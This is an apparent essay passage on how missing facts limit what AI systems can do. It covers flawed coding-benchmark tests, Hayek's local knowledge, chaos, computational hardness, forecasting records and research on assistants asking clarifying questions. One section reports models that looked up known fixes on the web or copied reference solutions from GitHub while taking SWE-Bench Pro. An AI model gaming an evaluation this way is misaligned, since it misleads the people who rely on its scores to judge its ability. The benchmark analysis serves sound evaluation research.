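A more capable AI will have more ways of finding things out, but it can use them only if the task allows it. For example, an expert who doesn't know a safe's combination could feel the lock for evidence, drill the safe open without the combination, or try every setting if allowed a million attempts. When the task allows none of these, the expert is no better off than anyone else who doesn't know the combination.

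It seems best to say that ignorance limits what an AI can do in a given situation, without assuming that the AI lacks skill. One way to tell whether it does is to supply the missing fact and change nothing else. If the AI then succeeds, it lacked only that fact. Researchers who test AI on programming problems recently came close to running this experiment, after discovering that many of their tests depended on facts the problems left out.

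### Hidden tests for things the task never mentioned

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its problems from real software projects. In each problem, someone reported a fault or asked for an improvement, and a developer changed the code to deal with it. The AI receives the report and the code as it stood before that change, and has to write its own change. The AI doesn't see the tests that came with the developer's change, but its code has to pass all of them.

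One problem, pylint-4551, concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. In the report, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold, and asks for output such as `a : String`. The developer who resolved the report added a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the report, but the hidden tests import the function before they do anything else. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many valid solutions fail with an import error as a result.

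Here the wanted detail *X* is the name of a function, and *C* is the report together with the code. Unless the AI has seen the answer somewhere, its chance of passing is no higher than the chance that the most likely name is correct, however well it programs. The person who wrote the report almost certainly did not care what the function was called, and the name limits the AI's score only because the tests accept a single one. On this problem, an AI could therefore satisfy the user more often than it could pass the tests.

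The problem had passed an earlier screening meant to remove such cases. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three judging each one. They flagged 38.3% for descriptions that left too much open and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. These figures are probably on the high side because OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so one developer's objection was enough to flag a problem.

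One of the flagged problems was based on a report that the software library scikit-learn ignored a certain setting. To pass, the AI had to produce a warning in the developers' exact words. The developers chose those words after the report was written, in a discussion the AI could not see, so no one could have inferred them from the report.

OpenAI kept 500 problems and called the set SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. Some of the gain could have come from keeping easier problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded problems had been impossible.

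By early 2026 the best systems were solving about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. In February OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They demanded particular details of implementation, as with `get_annotation`, and so rejected solutions that worked.
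- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for functions that the description did not ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

One task with tests that were too wide came from sympy, a library for doing algebra by computer. A developer had fixed three faults in one function with a single change. The problem description covered only one fault, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two. This is more like a hidden want than the function name was, since the project's maintainers presumably did want all three faults fixed.

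The 59.4% is a share of the problems that were difficult for o3, not of the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If no model could solve those 82 and the other problems were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI did not make this calculation, but the result suggests that the remaining failures may have been due more to the benchmark than to the models.

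GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django, the software in question, had probably gained such a parameter around version 4.1. Its training data had evidently included information about this later change.

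OpenAI then checked for similar knowledge in three models, one of its own and two from other companies. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's ID.

The formula still holds, because *C* includes what a model has learned in training. These models had, in effect, seen the paper with the combination on it. Two equally skilled programmers could therefore get different scores on the same problem if only one had seen the answer.

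### A score above the apparent ceiling

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The benchmark's makers had tried to close the gaps by adding written requirements to each task and describing any new functions that the tests would use. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%).

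In one of the broken tasks, the instructions showed a line of text beginning with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so an AI that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no system could score above 70%, yet the best scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI doesn't reconcile the 30% figure with these scores, so the explanation below is an inference, though most of it is arithmetic.

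Some "broken" tasks can still be passed. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. By the agents' count, 531 tasks were not broken, so a system with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105.

| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks that a score of 80.3% could include | 56 | 105 |
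| Tasks whose main fault was tests that checked too little | about 30 | about 69 |

The last row accounts for part of the gap. Some tasks were broken because their tests left out much of what the instructions asked for, which raises scores by letting incomplete work pass. But even if the system passed every such task, at least 26 other broken tasks would remain to be explained according to the agents' count, and 36 according to the engineers'.

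Many systems also had access to the answers while they worked. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. In 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro, the model had found the known fix, usually on the public web and sometimes in the project's own history, instead of working it out. When the model couldn't access either source, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

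Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report a similar pattern for another frontier model. The model had copied the reference solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the projects, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

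Jain's figures also suggest that the model didn't need most of the answers it looked up. The 63% of successes where it looked up the answer amount to about 55% of all tasks, yet closing off the sources lowered the score by only 14 points.

The model's score of 73.0% without the sources is close to the share of tasks that OpenAI did not consider broken, which is 66% or 73% depending on the count. The totals do not show whether the tasks it failed were the broken ones, so they do not establish that it solved all the others. It may also have remembered some answers from training or guessed a few unstated details correctly, and the auditors may have judged some tasks too harshly.

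### Ambiguity that the code resolves

That last possibility depends on how the auditors decided that a fact was missing. Programmers often receive vague instructions and find what they need in the code. Suppose a task says that a function should reject invalid dates, but doesn't specify which type of error to raise. If every similar function in the project raises the same type, a competent programmer will copy it, and the ceiling is close to 1. If the project uses two types about equally often, the ceiling for the same request is about one half.

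OpenAI tried to separate such cases by giving its investigating agents the whole project. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. The agents could then read the surrounding code, run the tests, and study how earlier attempts had failed. They examined each task several times independently before a researcher decided. A task counted as underspecified only if the tests enforced a requirement that the instructions left out and that a solver could not reasonably infer.

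Five engineers reviewed each task. They began with the instructions, the tests and the reference solution, and looked at the agents' analysis only after forming a view. They judged more tasks to be broken than the agents did, possibly because they knew the surrounding code less well and thought some details were missing that a search of the project would have found. OpenAI instead thinks the agents' labels are conservative, because the engineers often saw several faults in one task. Both explanations could be partly right.

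Hindsight may have affected both reviews, because a reviewer who knows the answer may overestimate how easy it was to infer. The function name `get_annotation` seems natural to anyone who has just read it in the tests, but someone who had to think of a name might have found `read_type_hint` or `annotation_for` just as natural.

### Supplying the missing sentence

Dan and colleagues avoided the problem of hindsight when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. After one engineer corrected a task's instructions, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, tried to solve it from the new text. They kept the correction only if the second engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This is about as direct a check as possible that the instructions and the code together contain what a competent person needs.

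They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 of these, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions did not state. One such task involved a program that scans the applications installed on a Mac. If the program could not read an application's name, it was supposed to use the name of the application's folder. Two of the AI setups did this and reported `Sample.app`. The tests accepted only `Sample`, because the original developer's code removed the `.app` ending, a step the instructions did not mention.

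Dan and colleagues ran four setups on the original task, and none passed. They then added to the instructions that the program should remove the ending, and clarified what it should do with fields it could not read, but did not change the hidden test. All five systems they checked on the new version passed. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every original setup had failed 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

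These results come close to testing what happens when a capable agent is given the fact it lacks, like a man at a safe who is told the combination. Claude Opus 5 was used both before and after the repairs. It could already write the code for the Mac scan, and a few words were enough for it to succeed where it had failed.

The overall scores are weaker evidence on this point. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, but better instructions account for only part of that result, because Dan and colleagues also discarded 89 faulty tasks and corrected many errors in the grading software. Some of the 141 tasks with unstated requirements may also have been solvable before they were repaired. Most of those repairs came from a final check of the whole set, not from a confirmed complaint about the task, and an unstated detail may be easy to guess.

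The repaired benchmark also shows that information alone doesn't guarantee success. Claude Opus 5 solves 98.0% of the 51 hardest tasks, while the smaller model Haiku 5.5 solves 52.9% with the same instructions. At least one system has solved each task, so Haiku 5.5's failures on these tasks probably reflect a lack of skill.

Adding the missing facts can make the instructions so detailed that they give away the solution. Dan and colleagues wanted instructions to describe any behaviour that the tests check, but not how to program it. They discarded a task when a test depended on how the original developer happened to write the code, because fair instructions would have revealed the answer. They also found 22 tasks whose instructions already gave away too much.

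Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) words its requests loosely, like messages between colleagues, whereas a SWE-Bench Pro instruction it displays for comparison runs to 6,008 characters. An AI agent grades the results by following expert-written recipes and writing tests to suit each solution. If it does this well, a solution can use any sensible function name without losing marks. Grading can still cover important project conventions that the request leaves out, since an AI can learn those by reading the code.

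## Facts about the task that are local, tacit or unpredictable

An AI can learn a software project's conventions from its code, but other facts leave no such record. Suppose the best man speaks just before the user at her sister's wedding and tells the childhood story she was about to open with. Everyone in the room has now heard it, so she needs another opening. An assistant that finished the toast last week doesn't know what happened at the wedding, even if it understands her perfectly.

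### Knowledge spread among many people

Economists met the same problem when they debated whether a central authority could plan a whole economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody could ever put all the relevant facts before a single mind. He was willing to suppose that a committee of experts could have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on facts about particular times and places. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows that a cargo ship is about to leave half empty.

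Hayek doubted that such knowledge could reach the centre intact. Statisticians lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter a great deal to a particular decision. Circumstances also change from day to day, so a report may be out of date when it arrives. The philosopher Michael Polanyi later pointed out that people know more than they can tell. You can recognize a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how, and the user may see that her sister is close to tears without being able to say how she knows.

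Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI can now collect much of this knowledge. Software can read old paper records, learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns that no one knew. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from sales data. In the 1980s, a system at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters already used live forecasts of customer traffic to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

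This is a good answer to Hayek's point about statistics, since a central computer can store every sale, so it doesn't have to work from averages. It also partly answers Polanyi, because an AI can learn a skill from enough examples even if no expert can explain it. The Bulwark's *An Unexpected Role for AI in the Workplace* describes a study by Brynjolfsson and others of more than 5,000 customer support staff, which suggests that AI chat software could even help people strengthen tacit social skills.

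But an AI can learn only from what someone or something has recorded. A till records that a customer bought peppermint ice cream, not that she bought it for a neighbour who has since moved away. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people on the spot often read faces and voices better than machines do, and that AI does worse in rare situations and with very unusual preferences. They expect these human advantages to shrink. However, better learning cannot supply a fact that nothing has recorded, or deliver one faster than a signal can travel. A rover on Mars has to make some decisions for itself because messages from Earth take minutes to arrive.

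People also need a reason to find local facts out in the first place. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager decides how much effort to put into learning what the neighbourhood likes. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination raises the return on her effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated return that she could obtain without headquarters. If AI makes her knowledge transferable, moving ownership of the café to headquarters strengthens her incentive only if

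$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

If she could get half the return on her own, coordination would have to multiply it by more than 2.5. Otherwise she has less reason to learn about the neighbourhood, and the AI at headquarters may have less local knowledge to collect.

An assistant can also be used locally, away from headquarters. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, argues that knowledge can also flow the other way, as when a restaurant owner uses AI to forecast demand as well as a large chain would. Hayek allowed that others can use local knowledge if the person who holds it actively cooperates. An assistant on the user's phone could hear the best man's speech, or she could tell it what he said, and it could suggest another opening before she stood up. This supports the weak claim, but the strong claim fails here because the best man may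 not have chosen his story until that morning.

Hayek also noticed how little people need to know to act well. When tin becomes scarce, the people who use it see a higher price and buy less. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

### Chaos and steering

Even someone who has measured everything there is to measure can't predict some facts about the future. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. For example, you could start with a number between 0 and 1, and at each step double it and drop any whole-number part. In binary, each step removes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left. If you measured only the first ten binary digits at the start, you know nothing about the number after ten steps.

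If the error doubles at each step, an initial error ε₀ becomes 2ⁿε₀ after *n* steps. A forecast that can tolerate an error of Δ therefore lasts for

$$n=\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}$$

steps. Ten more binary digits make the first measurement 1,024 times as precise but extend the forecast by only ten steps. If the error instead grew by the same amount at each step, in proportion to the initial error, the same improvement would make the forecast last 1,024 times as long. Looking a hundred steps ahead in the chaotic system takes a hundred binary digits, or about thirty decimal ones, which is far beyond the precision of any physical measurement.

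Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that even a system with unlimited computing power would face limits in predicting chaotic systems. Measuring devices have finite precision, outside forces disturb the system, and quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Their standard example is the weather, for which they put the limit of useful forecasts at about ten days. That figure comes from a 2012 book, so it describes the simulations of that time and not a fixed law. They add that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict what it will do on a given day. For example, anyone can guess that July will be warmer than January without being able to forecast the weather on a date two years away.

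The earlier argument from physics assumed that a strong enough system could compute what a person wants from measurements of her brain. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in living sense organs can all behave chaotically, though each can also behave regularly. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether errors in measuring atoms grow into errors in predicting behaviour, but they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. That seems plausible for the exact words someone will say next Tuesday, but less so for her stable wants, since a person whose brain is chaotic in its details could still consistently dislike public speaking. Experiments are needed to find out how well AI predicts particular people.

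Readers of the post objected that an intelligent agent can act on a system as well as predict it. One pointed out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it, so she never has to forecast a long series of bounces. Another observed that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer, because a tiny push now can make a large difference later.

The doubling example shows that steering a system can be much easier than predicting it. Predicting a hundred steps ahead takes a hundred digits at the start, but an agent that can push the system needs only about one new digit per step, because each new digit cancels one doubling of the error. The agent has to keep measuring and pushing, or the system soon stops doing what the agent intended. One reader added that other agents may notice the pushes and work against them, or make their own choices at random so that nobody can anticipate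 those choices.

An agent can also choose a plan that works whatever happens. The assistant cannot know whether the guests will laugh at the first joke, but it can write a toast that doesn't depend on a laugh, or give the user a second joke that she can drop if the first falls flat. If the plan works equally well either way, the fact is no longer relevant. This answers the objection from chaos for many tasks, but not when the task is to make the prediction, or when the AI has to commit to one course and can't adjust it later.

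### Facts that cost too much to work out

A fact may also be out of reach because working it out from what the AI already knows would take too long. The formula for the capability ceiling doesn't account for this time, since it covers every possible way of turning evidence into a choice, including ways that no computer could carry out in time. Moore's example of the perfect logician at the safe is unrealistic for the same reason.

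Suppose the user also wants help seating sixty guests at three tables, with a list of pairs who must not sit together. If we ignore the number of chairs, there are 3⁶⁰ arrangements, or about 4 × 10²⁸. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than 1,300 years to check them all. Ordinary software can usually solve a problem of this size very quickly because it rules out huge numbers of arrangements at once, but nobody knows a method that stays fast on every such list as the number of guests grows.

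A finished seating plan is easy to check, since you only have to go down the list of pairs. Computer scientists don't know whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, a question they call P versus NP. If the answer is yes, a fast method exists for seating plans and many other problems. But as Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) points out, a proof would not necessarily provide a shortcut fast enough to use.

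AI has proved two results that bear on these limits. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), it implies that for a range of optimization problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard technique provides is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Settling for nearly the best answer therefore doesn't always avoid the difficulty. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic relative of the claim that P and NP differ. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), they proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from an *n* × *n* grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

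These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular user's seating plan may be easy. Similarly, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, but a programmer can still prove that some programs stop.

Greater capability helps more with facts that are hard to compute than with missing evidence. An encrypted message and the public key used to make it may together determine the original text, which is then protected by the amount of computation needed to recover it. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December 2026 US officials disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, though the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. A better method can reduce the computation needed to work out a fact, but it can't reveal the best man's story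 if he hasn't chosen it yet.

### What the forecasting record can show

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, thinks many social outcomes will remain unpredictable. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarizes his argument, which builds on Hayek's later work on complex systems. Whether two people fall in love may depend on their childhoods and on that morning's weather, and nobody could collect all the data. He also cites a competition in which 160 teams predicted how families would fare and did only slightly better than chance. Sunstein attributes this unpredictability to missing data, not to a defect specific to AI. He concedes that a powerful AI with rich enough data might give accurate probabilities even for complex events. Those would be enough for many tasks. For example, a user who knows there is a 30% chance of rain can decide whether to hire a tent.

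AI has become very good at estimating such probabilities. In September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

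Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, bears on Polanyi's point. It argues that AI lacks the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living, but can make up for this by doing far more research. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's electoral board.

These results are a reason to doubt any general claim that human affairs are too complex for AI to forecast. They don't refute Sunstein, because the tournament questions are mostly about public events a few months away, which are not much like whether two strangers will fall in love. In the spring series that *FutureEval Spring Results* describes, typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date.

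Nor does a tie with the best humans show how much better a forecaster could do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that forecasting skill has no absolute scale, since even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are easy. A common way of scoring forecasts makes the difficulty precise. Suppose the available evidence gives an event a probability *p*, and the forecaster states a probability *f*. Let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected squared error is

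$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-o)^2\big]=(f-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Better reasoning can reduce the first term to zero, but only new evidence can reduce the second. The second term is 0.25 for a fair coin. A person who answers 50% to every question gets the same score on coin flips as on questions whose answers are in any encyclopedia.

Researchers see only the sum of the two terms. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had an average squared error of 0.083 on 57 questions taken from prediction markets. If the second term averaged 0.08, they were almost as good as anyone could be with that evidence, but if it averaged 0.02, most of their error was avoidable. An AI that tied with them would get the same score either way, so the tie wouldn't show how much it could still improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models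 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) therefore treats the human score as a reference point that AI may pass. Its human forecasts date from 2024, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Dominus also compares forecasters with market prices, which combine the knowledge of many traders much as Hayek described. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, includes the current price in its market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without the price, the benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5, while always answering 50% would score 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but repeating it would have scored 70.93. It is still possible to score above the price. The best AI system, from the company Cassi, did so, and the result looks significant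 if that system is tested alone (p = 0.004).

Success on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. In November an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude's help. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, though a single surprise does not show that 5% was the wrong estimate.

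To find the limit itself, researchers would need to run the same events many times, which they can't do with an election or a wedding. The Forecasting Research Institute can come close with Freeciv, a computer strategy game it uses to study forecasts about causes. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to see how often each outcome follows from the same position. That gives them an estimate of *p*, and so of how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable.

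## Finding out what a user wants from context, history and questions

An assistant can ask its user about an unstated want, whereas a forecaster has to wait to learn who won an election. But the user may have many unstated wants, and each answer takes some of her time.

### How much there is to say

Suppose the user is also helping to plan the wedding and can choose from 20 optional extras, such as a band, a dance floor and a second photographer. There are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible packages of one or more extras. If each extra is worth the same to her whatever else she gets, the assistant needs only 20 numbers and can value any package by adding them up. But a dance floor may be worth little without a band, and a second photographer may add little to the first. If extras can affect each other's value in any way, the assistant needs a separate number for each of the 1,048,575 packages.

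Asking clever questions does not always take less communication than having someone describe their preferences in full. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied auctions in which the value of one item depends on which others the bidder gets, as with licences to use radio frequencies. They proved that if people's values can be anything, any procedure certain to find the best division of *L* items between two people must convey at least 2<sup>*L*</sup> − 1 numbers, as many as one person would need to describe her values in full. To establish that a division is the best, the procedure has to find prices for all the packages at which neither person would rather have a different one, and with unrestricted values no price can be worked out from the others. The result holds even if both people are perfectly honest.

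Accepting a worse division reduces the number of questions less than one would expect. Giving all the items to whichever person values the full set more guarantees at least half of the best possible total value. With 20 items, guaranteeing more than half can take answers to at least 184,756 yes/no questions.

The theorem concerns two or more people, so it doesn't directly cover one user briefing an assistant. If she already knows which package she wants, she can name it by saying yes or no to each of the 20 extras. The difficulty returns if the best choice also depends on something only the assistant knows, such as the suppliers' separate price for every package. The best package is the one whose value to her most exceeds its price, and finding it is mathematically the same as dividing the extras between her and the suppliers. The assistant could send her the price list, but it is as long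 as a list of what every package is worth to her.

Real wants are almost certainly simpler. Nobody has a million separate opinions about wedding extras, so a person's values must come from something shorter, such as a budget and a few tastes. If extras affect each other only in pairs, 210 numbers are enough, 20 for the extras and 190 for the pairs. Nisan and Segal also show that when items are substitutes in a certain strict sense, one price per item is enough to support the best division. If each extra only adds less the more a person already has, finding the best division can still take 184,755 numbers. Offering the items one at a time to whoever would gain more takes only 40 numbers and secures at least half the best total value.

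Good guesses further reduce the number of questions the assistant needs to ask. If it has no idea about twenty independent yes/no details, it needs twenty answers. If it can guess each one with 90% accuracy, as in the earlier example, each detail carries only about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the minimum falls to about 9.4 answers on average. It can get close to that by asking about several details at once. With 99% accuracy, the minimum is about 1.6. A more capable assistant should therefore have less to ask, but as long as any of its guesses could be wrong, it can't be certain without asking something.

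### Evidence in the wording

The request itself is evidence the user has already supplied. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, tested whether large language models (LLMs) respond to what a user is asking for or to how she happens to phrase it. Suppose she asks how many bottles of champagne to buy. The answer should change if the number of guests rises from 60 to 120, but not if she rewords the question. Their method splits the variance of a model's numerical answers into three shares:

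$$1=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_I\big(\mathbb{E}[v\mid I]\big)}_{\text{intent}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p\mid I}(\mathbb{E}[v\mid p])\big]}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(v\mid p)\big]}_{\text{residual}}$$

Here *v* is the answer, scaled so that its total variance is 1, *I* is what the user is asking for, and *p* is the exact wording. The residual share is the variation that remains when someone repeatedly asks the model the same question in the same words.

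Kunievsky and Evans used 24 estimation questions on subjects such as travel and personal finance. Each had 12 versions with different details and ten wordings, produced by translating the question through several languages and back into English. They tested five Llama and Gemma models. In the two smallest, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers, and neither intent nor wording explained most of the rest. In the three larger models, intent accounted for about half. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, and a model with 12 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 70 billion.

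The question includes the number of guests, so this is evidence about how models interpret what the user said, not how well they fill in what she left out. The method also doesn't check whether the answers are sensible, so a model that always recommended ten bottles per guest would get a perfect score. All five models are weak by current standards, so the results are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

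### Evidence in the user's history

A user's past behaviour may show what she wants now. In *IntPro*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to infer the purpose of a person's action and to decide each time whether to look up that person's past behaviour first. Their data were passages that readers had highlighted in articles, lines spoken by scripted characters, and posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. A reader who highlights a technical term, for example, may want a definition, a comparison or the history of the idea. The table gives the accuracy of their strongest model.

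| Use of the person's history | Highlighted passages | Dialogue | Weibo posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 48.7% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Always | 45.4% | 66.9% | 77.2% |
| When the model chooses | 51.5% | 69.7% | 79.6% |
| Best choice each time, with hindsight | 57.5% | 76.5% | 85.6% |

Always consulting the history made the model less accurate on two of the three datasets. An ideal reasoner could ignore unhelpful evidence, so more evidence can't lower the capability ceiling, but it may mislead a real model. In one case, the line "You are really good" might have been sarcastic, and four earlier examples of the same character praising people helped the model interpret it correctly. In another, a character said "Just do nothing" as advice, but the model took it as opposition because the history was full of denials.

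Better models should make fewer mistakes of that kind. But even with perfect hindsight about when to look, the model would have been wrong about 14% to 42% of the time, and it only had to choose from 7 to 30 broad categories, much coarser than the details of a toast. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the errors came from weak reasoning and how many from evidence that fit more than one purpose.

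### When a question is worth asking

If the request and the history leave a relevant fact open, the assistant can ask, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for when it should. For each possible question *q*, it subtracts the cost *c* of answering from the value of the information:

$$\text{NetVoI}(q)=\text{VoI}(q)-c$$

The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs, and repeats the calculation. When no question has a positive net value, it acts on what it knows.

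If the chance that the sister minds were one in a hundred instead of one in ten, asking about the engagement story would be worth only 0.16, down from 1.6 in the earlier example. But suppose that telling the story to a sister who minds would end their friendship, and that this outcome has a value of −1,000 instead of −10. Asking is then worth 3.96, even though the assistant is still 99% sure that she doesn't mind, because without asking it would have to leave out a story that is almost certainly welcome.

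Dong and colleagues therefore criticize assistants that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. In their method, a language model estimates how likely each possible want is, generates possible user answers to a question, and re-estimates the likelihoods given each answer. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it looks only one question ahead, so it may never ask two questions whose answers are useful only in combination.

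Giving every question the same penalty is also a simplification. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds an extra penalty for questions that are hard to read and another for questions whose answers are unlikely to help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that depend on one person. If an agent searches for a missing fact itself, she is free to help with the other tasks, but each failed search makes the next slightly less likely to succeed.

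Some questions are worth asking even if the assistant is sure of the answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer can grant permission as well as provide information. The assistant may have no doubt that the user wants printed copies of her toast, but it still has a reason to ask "Shall I order them?" if it needs her permission to spend her money.

### Learning what to ask

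M R and colleagues trained a small language model to ask better questions. They began with very detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, and hid between one and fifteen of them. A second model rewrote the remaining details as an ordinary request. The small model could then question a simulated user who had the full description but answered only what the model asked. The model's reward was the share of hidden details it included in its final description.

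When the assistants had to guess without asking questions, the trained one did no better than the untrained one, recovering 13.6% of the hidden details compared with 14.8%. When each could ask as many questions as there were hidden details, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% and the untrained one 27.7%. A larger model might guess more of the details from the request, but this experiment supports the weak claim much more than the strong one.

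M R and colleagues also trained a version on impatient simulated users, who might stop answering at any point, expecting it to learn to ask its most valuable questions first. With impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, no better than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained on patient users. The researchers therefore tested the patient-trained version with real people.

Seventy-six participants each looked at six photographs, one at a time, and tried to get the assistant to produce a matching image. They could answer up to fifteen questions per photograph and stop whenever they liked. With the trained assistant they answered 2.8 questions on average, compared with 4.9 for the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The trained assistant's questions also improved the images more, raising their similarity to the photograph by an average of 0.0160, compared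 with 0.0085 for the untrained one, on a scale where 1 means identical. But its questions were about 21 words longer, and participants wrote longer answers, so fewer questions did not mean less reading and writing.

The participants had the photograph in front of them throughout, so they could look up the correct answer to almost any question. Their wants were hidden only from the questioner. Someone who wants "a picture for the invitation" may have no original to consult.

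An assistant also has to interpret the answers correctly. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from her current account and leaves her with overdraft fees. To study such cases, Sikes and Sreedharan built 500 planning puzzles about tasks such as stacking blocks and directing rovers. They gave models some of a user's goals and her plan, which rested on mistaken beliefs about the starting situation, and the models had to work out her unstated goals.

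None of the models asked a question on its own, which is unsurprising because the prompts told them to name the goals. Sikes and Sreedharan then had the models ask questions, which another language model answered in the user's place. With questions, Gemma identified exactly the hidden goals in 55% of the block-stacking puzzles, up from 18%, but Qwen's share on the rover puzzles fell from 56% to 52%.

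This is partly because the simulated user sometimes gave false answers, such as saying that the list of stated goals was complete. The models also became more likely to add goals the user didn't have. Real people can mislead an assistant too, sometimes about their own reasons, so it may be hard to get a fact in a usable form even from someone who knows it.

### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

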